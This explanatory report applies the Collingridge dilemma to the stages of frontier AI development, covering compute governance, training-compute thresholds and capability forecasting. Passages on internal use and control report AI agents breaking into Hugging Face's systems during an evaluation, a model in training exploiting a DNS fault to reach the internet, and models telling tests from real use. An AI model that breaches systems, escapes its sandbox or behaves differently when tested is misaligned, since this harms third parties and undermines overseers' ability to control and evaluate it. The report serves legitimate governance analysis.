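# The Collingridge dilemma across the stages of frontier AI development

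## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and what are the stages of frontier AI development?

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. Nobody can foresee a technology's effects early in its life, and by the time people can, the technology is difficult to change. David Collingridge, who worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in England, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite it to describe the position of governments facing AI as a whole. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the development of a single frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A developer buys chips, trains the model, tests it and releases it, and someone could stop the process at any of these stages. The stages differ in what that person would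 know and how much good stopping would still do.

### Collingridge's argument

Collingridge argues that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The philosopher Marvin Croy explains the rest of the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). While a technology is young, people lack this knowledge, which is the information problem. Once it is mature, they have the knowledge, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", which is the power problem.

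Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the changes in social life. Those effects are now obvious, but they are hard to address quickly because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies develop around the first one and come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others.

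Croy restates this as a formal dilemma, which shows where someone could resist it. The first premise is that control through early prediction fails because the predictions are unreliable. The second is that control through later reaction fails because the technology has become rigid. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), a paper on studying technologies before they exist, suggests answering the first premise by predicting possible futures sooner, or the second by keeping regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence as it comes in.

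*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) criticizes Collingridge for not being very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness hardly matters for cars, whose early and late stages are decades apart, but it matters a good deal for a model that goes from first training step to public release within months. A useful account of the dilemma for such a model has to be precise to the month.

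Most restatements of the dilemma for AI treat the technology as a whole. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. They risk ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, and they leave societies exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

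### His remedy, and its price

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) reviewed Collingridge's work and its use by later writers on responsible innovation. They found that these writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his thinking. Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes the same point about AI, arguing that the dilemma results from human decisions and institutions and is not fixed.

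Collingridge gave up on prediction. Following Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by exposing errors, he took error to be unavoidable, and he argued that people choose new technologies under ignorance and not merely under risk. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability and pick the option with the highest expected gain. Under ignorance, the list is incomplete, so the decision-maker can't calculate expected gains but can still ask which choice will do the least damage if it turns out to be wrong.

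His answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon remove. Collingridge treated this as equivalent to two other rules, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open. Genus and Stirling supply the finer points:

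- The "control cost" of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where nobody knows this cost in advance, an option with low fixed costs is preferable, because abandoning it wastes less.
- A technology is insensitive to error when people need little time to find and fix a mistake, and when having made it changes the final payoff only slightly.
- A system of many small units leaves more options open than a few very large ones.

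Collingridge also listed four warning signs of inflexible technology: long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A frontier training run in a purpose-built data center shows all four signs, so by his criteria it warrants caution even before considering what the model might do.

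Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy thinks the expense makes the strong form of the remedy unworkable. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew that cars would pollute the air. A developer told to take the most corrigible path therefore cannot tell which path that is, or how much corrigibility to pay for. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) raises much the same objection, that designing a technology to be flexible already takes some foresight about the problems it may cause.

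Croy's objection looks right against Collingridge's claim that one can judge a system's flexibility without information about its surroundings. It has less force for a frontier model, because developers already know some of the hazards and can estimate how much computation it takes to monitor for them. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of how its models use tools, to look for hazards such as unauthorised access and data theft. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the system adds an estimated 20% to the computation that it monitors. A company can weigh that 20% against the danger of a break-in, but Croy's objection still holds for dangers nobody has thought of, because a company can't estimate what monitoring for them would take.

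Croy argues that people can predict the effects of most technologies to some degree, which puts them somewhere between complete ignorance and knowing too late. How well they can predict is an empirical question. On this view, the dilemma concerns two quantities that change during development, how predictable a technology's effects are and how easily people can still control it, and one can try to measure both.

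Collingridge's remedy differs from the precautionary principle, though readers sometimes confuse the two. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A stricter version forbids a new technology until its developers have shown that it does no harm. Collingridge would let people go ahead as long as the decision remains easy to reverse. A precautionary check on AI development places the burden of proof on developers, as the stricter version does, but it doesn't require them to prove harmlessness. Development may not continue past a certain point until specified evidence of acceptable risk exists.

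### The five stages of a model's life

Companies divide AI development into different stages. OpenAI's policy statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has three: research, in which the company trains and tests models inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use the models for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Five stages work better for deciding where to put a check, because "research" covers everything from the first training step to a finished model, and the company buys the machines before that stage begins.

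Developers seldom publish a timetable or budget for each stage, so the durations below are rough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that acquiring the data, specialised labour and computing resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in total.

**Compute acquisition.** The developer buys or rents specialised chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. A new data center can take a year or more to build, while renting space in an existing one is much quicker. The industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars on this stage, far more than any one model costs, because the same machines train many models and serve their users. At the end of this stage the developer has hardware and a plan, but no model to examine.

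**Pre-training** is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data. The model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Each time the model predicts wrongly, the training procedure adjusts the weights a little. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips and has traditionally used most of the computation that goes into a model. The result is a file of weights for a model that can continue a text fluently but is an awkward assistant.

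**Post-training** turns the pre-trained model into a usable and more capable system. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Post-training takes weeks to months, and a developer may repeat it several times on the same pre-trained model. It used to be the smaller part of the work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability used to come largely from bigger models and longer initial training, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. By the end of this stage, the developer has something close to the final product.

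A developer can pause post-training while its other work continues. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued. The pause followed a July incident, reported by the independent evaluator METR, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also gave the more general reason that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

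**Testing and internal use.** Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do and try to defeat its safeguards. Employees also begin to use it in their own work. This stage typically lasts weeks or months before release, and its main costs are staff time, computation for the tests and delayed sales. It produces evidence about the model and perhaps some corrections to it.

Using a model can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Internal use also gives a model more ways to do harm. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*,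 reports that OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model wider access to the internet, the Slack messaging system, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

**External release.** The developer makes the model available to outsiders, usually for months, until a successor replaces it. Most of the spending now goes on computing answers to users' requests. The developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

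In practice, developers don't follow this order strictly. They test throughout training, and may send a model back to post-training after a bad test result. The stages are best understood as a series of commitments, each of which someone could refuse to make.

### Knowledge and control

In this report, knowledge means how well the decision-maker can tell, at a given stage, what the model can do and what it tends to do. For example, a test may show that a model can write software for breaking into a computer without showing whether it would ever do so unasked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have also become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. This makes their tendencies harder to infer from tests.

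Control at a given stage means how much of the possible harm stopping or changing course would still prevent, and how much disruption that would cause. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can cut off further model output in a research workload within 35 seconds of the order, but a stop does not undo what the model has already done. On September 20, 2026, a model in training exploited a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The halt limited what could happen next, but it held up that work and came after the model had gained access. Some harm can therefore precede release, and control can already be incomplete while a model is still in training.

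The table shows how people commonly suppose the two quantities to change. Each entry is a hypothesis, and the later sections test it.

| Stage | Knowledge (hypothesis) | Control (hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute acquisition | Very low. No model exists, and the planned amount of training is the main clue. | Nearly complete. Stopping prevents all harm from the model and wastes little. |
| Pre-training | Low but rising, as the developer watches the model's predictions improve. | Very high. The cost of stopping grows with each week of computation. |
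| Post-training | Moderate. The model can attempt real tasks. | High. Most of the money has gone, but the model is still inside the company. |
| Testing and internal use | High. Direct measurements of the finished model exist. | Fairly high. Stopping forgoes revenue and may let rivals go ahead. |
| External release | Highest. Evidence from real use accumulates. | Low for a hosted model, and close to nil once the weights are public. |

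If the table is right in every row, no stage is best for both knowledge and control. Control is greatest before training starts and knowledge is greatest after release, so choosing when to check means trading one against the other. The right choice depends heavily on how knowledge and control change between those points. If knowledge stays poor until the model is finished and then jumps, while control holds up until the day of release, a single check just before release would provide most of the benefit. But if capable models can do serious damage during RL or internal use, that check would come too late to prevent some of the harm. The choice also depends on whether a company that has already spent money developing a model will stop, and on how much it is worth to wait for better information.

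### How a model differs from a car

The technologies Collingridge studied took decades to become entrenched, whereas a model's life lasts months. Before a model is released, no outside business has built anything on it, so entrenchment in his sense, with one technology depending on another, has hardly begun. Something else must mostly explain why an unreleased model is hard to stop. Competition is a likely explanation, and Collingridge listed it among the obstacles to controlling technology. Genus and Stirling report his view that rivalry between firms or nations narrows the options and makes the people in charge less able to think critically, until they compete only on how fast to move along one path.

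The short timescale also changes what counts as a quick correction. A statute that takes three years to pass may be quick by the car industry's standards and still arrive after several generations of models. Developers can act much faster. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is a false alarm. This is close to what Collingridge meant by corrigibility, though it covers only errors that the monitoring can detect.

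The other difference is that each model is one step in a series, so the dilemma arises twice, once for the model and once for the technology. For the technology, the dilemma is much as Collingridge described it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives. Withdrawing one model would barely change that number, because its users could switch to an older version or a competitor. A developer can therefore have a great deal of control over a particular model even though nobody has much control over AI as a whole.

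The series helps with knowledge, however. Collingridge thought that people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even when they knew little about how a new technology would work. Decisions about earlier models offer a far closer comparison than anything available to a government considering cars in 1908. But the releases that provide this experience also attract more users and investment, which entrenches the technology further.

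Data centers belong to both levels. Deciding not to build them constrains every model that would have run on them, including models nobody has designed yet, whereas halting a training run affects one model.

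## What can a check on chips and data centers achieve before a model exists?

Before training starts, a regulator has little to inspect. A frontier model is made from data, algorithms (the training methods) and compute (computing power). Data and algorithms are information, so people can easily copy and hide them, while compute comes from machines that someone has to manufacture, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes compute the most practical of the three to control.

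Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are practical to regulate. First, large clusters are easy to detect, because they fill buildings the size of football fields and need permits and a great deal of electricity. Second, the owner of a chip can cut off other people's access to it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Third, chips are easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure. Fourth, very few companies make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Supply grows slowly because a new chip factory takes years to build.

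A check at this stage could apply to the sale of chips, the construction of a data center or the plan for a training run.

### How big the sites are and how long they take

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data center in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third at about 824.

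Epoch AI's researchers infer these numbers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes from the cooling equipment visible on a site. They expect an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which would put New Carlisle between roughly 740 and 1,450 megawatts. That is accurate enough to tell a frontier site from an ordinary one, but not to enforce an exact limit from outside.

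Construction gives some warning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's records show that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had no working AI chips in September 2025 and the equivalent of about 450,000 Nvidia H100 chips by mid-April 2026. Microsoft is due to complete the site in 2028, at more than twice New Carlisle's present size. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

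These lead times give officials more time to intervene but less knowledge of what they are approving. An official asked to approve the Wisconsin site in 2025 would have had years to change course, but would also have been approving machines that will train models in 2028 with methods nobody had yet invented.

### From chips to training compute

The size of a training run follows from the hardware by multiplication:

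training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Take 100,000 such chips at 40% utilization for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

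100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The same calculation can estimate the compute used to train past models. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 40% utilization the run would have used roughly 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

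Today's largest sites could support much larger training runs. Epoch AI projected that New Carlisle would have the equivalent of about 820,000 H100s by late June 2026. If all of them were used to train one model for 90 days, again at 40% utilization, the run would reach about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for GPT-4. A developer can also link several sites, with some loss of efficiency, so its limit may be higher than that of its largest site.

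A regulator could ask a company how much compute it expects a training run to use, rather than work this out from satellite images. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that companies have good reason to estimate this accurately before they start, because the run will tie up tens of thousands of expensive chips. They can calculate it from the planned model design and amount of data. The regulator could then compare the estimate with the hardware the company controls.

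### What the chips do not reveal

Counting chips shows how large a training run could be, but not whether one will happen, because the same machines also run experiments and serve customers. It may also be hard to tell which company is using a site. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user.

A developer's stock of chips can be a misleading guide to the size of its training runs, as OpenAI's was in 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI needed its chips for serving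 users and running experiments, and it had found ways to improve a model after pre-training that took less compute.

Even an exact figure for a training run's compute is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same amount of training compute, yet the newer model scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference comes from better methods and data, which inspectors cannot see from outside a data center.

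Laws use training compute to pick out risky models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models above 10^26 FLOP. In Heim and Koessler's account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They still think it's the best available first filter, because officials can measure it early and cheaply, and because a developer who cuts compute to escape the rule generally gets a weaker model.

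Compute thresholds miss some dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, beat human experts using less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A specialised model of that size could be harmful while staying far below both legal thresholds. The US order included a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequences, in an attempt to cover such cases.

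*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends against using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A FLOP count can help regulators decide which developers to check, but it isn't evidence that the risk is acceptable.

### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

A limit set in FLOP becomes less strict over time, because developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens.

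In the best-known estimate (Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given capability falls about 3× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Its main estimate of the efficiency gain is about 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50× across model families.

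*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it measures the yearly decline in the lowest amount of compute used to reach each level of capability. The median decline was 16× a year, and an average using the author's subjective weights was 60×.

Suppose a government forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have some dangerous ability. The table shows what it would take to produce the same ability a year later, assuming H100-class chips at 40% utilization.

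| Efficiency gain in the year | Training compute needed | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None (start of the year) | 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | about 11,000 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 5,400 |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 2,000 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | about 540 |

If the computation needed for the run falls 3× a year, the limit weakens, but the government could correct it with an annual revision. If it falls 16× a year, the run would be below even the EU's threshold within a year, and it would need only 2,000 chips, which are far easier to hide than 32,000. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3× a year and concludes that monitoring must cover more and more hardware, or cover a great deal from the start.

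None of these estimates deserves much confidence. Researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, and many of the trend lines are based on only a few models. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for twelve months, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by an absurd factor of over 200 million. Epoch AI's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. A regulator who wanted to keep a compute limit equally strict would have to choose a rate from that range, and over two years the two ends compound to 4× and 2,500×.

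A binding limit may weaken more slowly than the highest estimates imply, because some of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation lets developers reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but it doesn't take them beyond what the larger model could do. If nobody has trained a model above the limit, developers have no such model to distill. A government that acts after such models exist loses this advantage.

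Some efficiency gains also appear only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs of language model. Most of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and its advantage grew with the size of the run. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, modern transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A limit on scale might therefore hold back part of the progress that would otherwise weaken the limit. But it would be unwise to count on this effect, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, many orders of magnitude below a frontier run, and Epoch AI notes that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute.

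Cheaper training weakens a limit on hardware, but whether this defeats the limit's purpose depends on the harm. If the danger is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, cheaper training eventually puts it within reach of people no hardware check will find. If the main danger comes from whichever models are the most capable in the world, hardware checks stay useful for longer. The most compute-intensive training runs have been growing about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they still need the biggest sites.

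### Is this a good place for a check?

The strongest argument for a check at this stage is that stopping costs little. A company that is refused permission before it orders chips loses little beyond the work it put into planning. It stands to lose far more once it has built a site, since these facilities cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But even then, if a government blocks one training run, the owner can use the same chips to serve existing models or rent them to someone else. The decision to build is therefore fairly corrigible by Collingridge's standard.

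Compute use is also comparatively easy to verify. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data. Testing a model's capabilities usually requires much closer access to the model.

Before a model exists, control is nearly complete only over the supply of chips as a whole. Refusing one company permission for one site prevents much less, because the company can rent capacity elsewhere.

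A serious objection to any check on chips or buildings is that it would also affect harmless uses. Most of the work in a large data center has nothing to do with training a dangerous model, and Sastry and colleagues warn that a quota on chip production would raise prices, hurting buyers who already struggle to afford compute. It would also discourage investment in factories that take years to build. Applying the check to large training runs instead of hardware would spare ordinary users, but somebody would then have to monitor what the machines are doing, and customers have legitimate reasons to keep their work private. Heim and Koessler's point about cloud providers only partly resolves this conflict, since a provider would still have to recognise which jobs are training runs.

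Limiting training runs but not chip purchases creates a different problem, because hardware accumulates. Suppose a government halts all large runs for a year while companies keep buying chips. At the recent rate, the capacity of the largest site would grow about 3.3×. If methods also improved by 3× to 6×, the first run after the halt could use the equivalent of 10 to 20 times as much compute as the last run before it. Without the halt, developers might well have reached the same point in smaller steps, through one or two intermediate models, and everyone would have learned something from each.

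A halt on training can end in a jump in training compute even if no chips sit idle, though people usually describe this as a problem of idle chips. A company can spend the year serving customers with its new machines, then switch them to training the day the halt ends. Serving customers recovers the cost of the hardware but doesn't prevent the jump.

One remedy is to limit the chips as well. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments buys most of the leading chips and releases them gradually. In their example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months and might fill only half of each order if progress looks too fast. This would spread the jump over several steps, but it would require enormous sums up front for chips that lose value in storage, and it would give a few officials power over a whole industry. A less drastic remedy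 is to end a halt in stages, raising the ceiling on run size as evidence comes in. This addresses the jump directly without requiring anyone to buy the chips. The objection also depends on efficiency improving at the usual rate during a halt, and it may improve more slowly if researchers need large runs to find out which ideas work. On balance, accumulated hardware is a good argument against a halt that ends all at once, but a much weaker one against checks on compute in general.

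The most reliable use of hardware checks is to support later ones. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could make access to large amounts of cloud computing conditional, for example on a developer submitting audit results, and could have the cloud provider cut off access if the developer breaks the rules. They would leave the decision to the regulator, because a provider earns money by granting access. Reporting requirements are even less burdensome. The 2023 US order made companies disclose the location and total computing power of any large cluster they acquired. Disclosure doesn't prevent harm by itself, but officials who later want to inspect or stop a training run need to know which data centers could be running it.

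## How well can a model's capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

Once a developer has chosen the size of a training run, it can forecast fairly accurately how well the finished model will predict text. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder. A regulator checking a model before pre-training would need a forecast of its capabilities, because good text prediction is not a concern in itself.

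### Forecasting the loss

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Better predictions lower the loss, and perfect prediction would bring it to zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses:

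L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
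- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B and β playing the same roles.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this run took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives

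L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now suppose a developer has ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so each grows by √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14.4% to 15.5% as the loss falls. Nobody could tell from either loss value whether the model can write a working program or help someone break into a computer network.

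The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team had rounded the printed constants too coarsely and stopped its fitting procedure too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give about 1.97 and 1.92 for the same two runs. The corrected formula still recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. But E, the estimated lowest possible loss, rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which puts Chinchilla about 0.16 above it instead of 0.25.

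Developers can forecast a model's loss from much smaller models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results.

However, the accuracy of a prediction depends on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on Delphi, a series of openly available models that share one training recipe. Using runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the best method predicted the loss of runs up to 333 times larger with an average error of 0.009, and an error of 0.032 on the largest run. A formula of the type used by Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted to the same small runs, had an average error of 0.149. This error is about twice the reduction in loss from ten times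 the compute in the example above, although the test text was different. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that this type of formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers noticed early that loss could fall smoothly while models' abilities changed abruptly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave the example of three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, of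 which addition is a tiny part.

They also thought that being able to predict a model's overall performance made its unpredictable specific abilities more dangerous. A developer that can count on a larger model being better overall has good reason to pay for training it, even without knowing which specific abilities it will have.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, an emergent ability cannot be predicted just by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. The paper's examples range from a technique for adding eight-digit numbers, which began to help at about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, to a test of word meanings called Word in Context, which needed 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

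Experts can also misread why a model fails. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, mainly because it was bigger. The same ability can also appear at different scales in different series of models. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and Google's LaMDA at about 10^23.

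*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford, argues that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model improves steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers starts near zero and then leaps. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that Schaeffer could also produce the effect deliberately by applying a similarly harsh score to an image model. Its article concludes that even artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable.

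Scoring that gives no partial credit doesn't fully explain why some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues considered this explanation and found that, on six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved steadily while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this didn't let anyone predict when the scores would rise, and that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't the issue.

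The harms that worry regulators also tend to involve tasks with all-or-nothing outcomes. An attack on a computer system, for example, usually fails if one essential step fails, so steady progress on each step can still produce a sudden rise in how often whole attacks succeed. Schaeffer's argument implies that someone who measured the separate steps might see the rise coming, but they would need to know in advance which steps to measure.

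Even a softer score doesn't always restore a clear trend. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem in multiple-choice tests to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, up from 20% for a smaller one. The larger model will still miss a question the smaller one got right if the probability of one wrong answer rises from 15% to 35%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probability the model will give each wrong option. On a set of school science questions, the probability of the correct answer in isolation tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was compared with those of the other options, the share fell to about 40%.

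### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

OpenAI tried to forecast one of GPT-4's abilities as well as its loss. It predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method needed problems that every small model could solve at least occasionally, so it could not forecast an ability that the small models lacked. On another test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

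Later researchers often forecast in two steps. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) first predicts a loss from a model's size and training data, then predicts the test score from that loss. Training the small models needed for the forecast took 1% of the compute used for the two target models. This approach is weakened by the fact that models with almost the same loss can perform quite differently on tasks, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes.

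Researchers still disagree about how often task scores follow a usable trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyzes existing models and concludes that task scores follow no predictable law in most cases. Some scores rise and then fall, some show no trend, and others jump. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted from the training budget. Both can be right, since a trend that holds on popular benchmarks may not hold on a new test. A developer would have to establish the trend for each test before relying on it.

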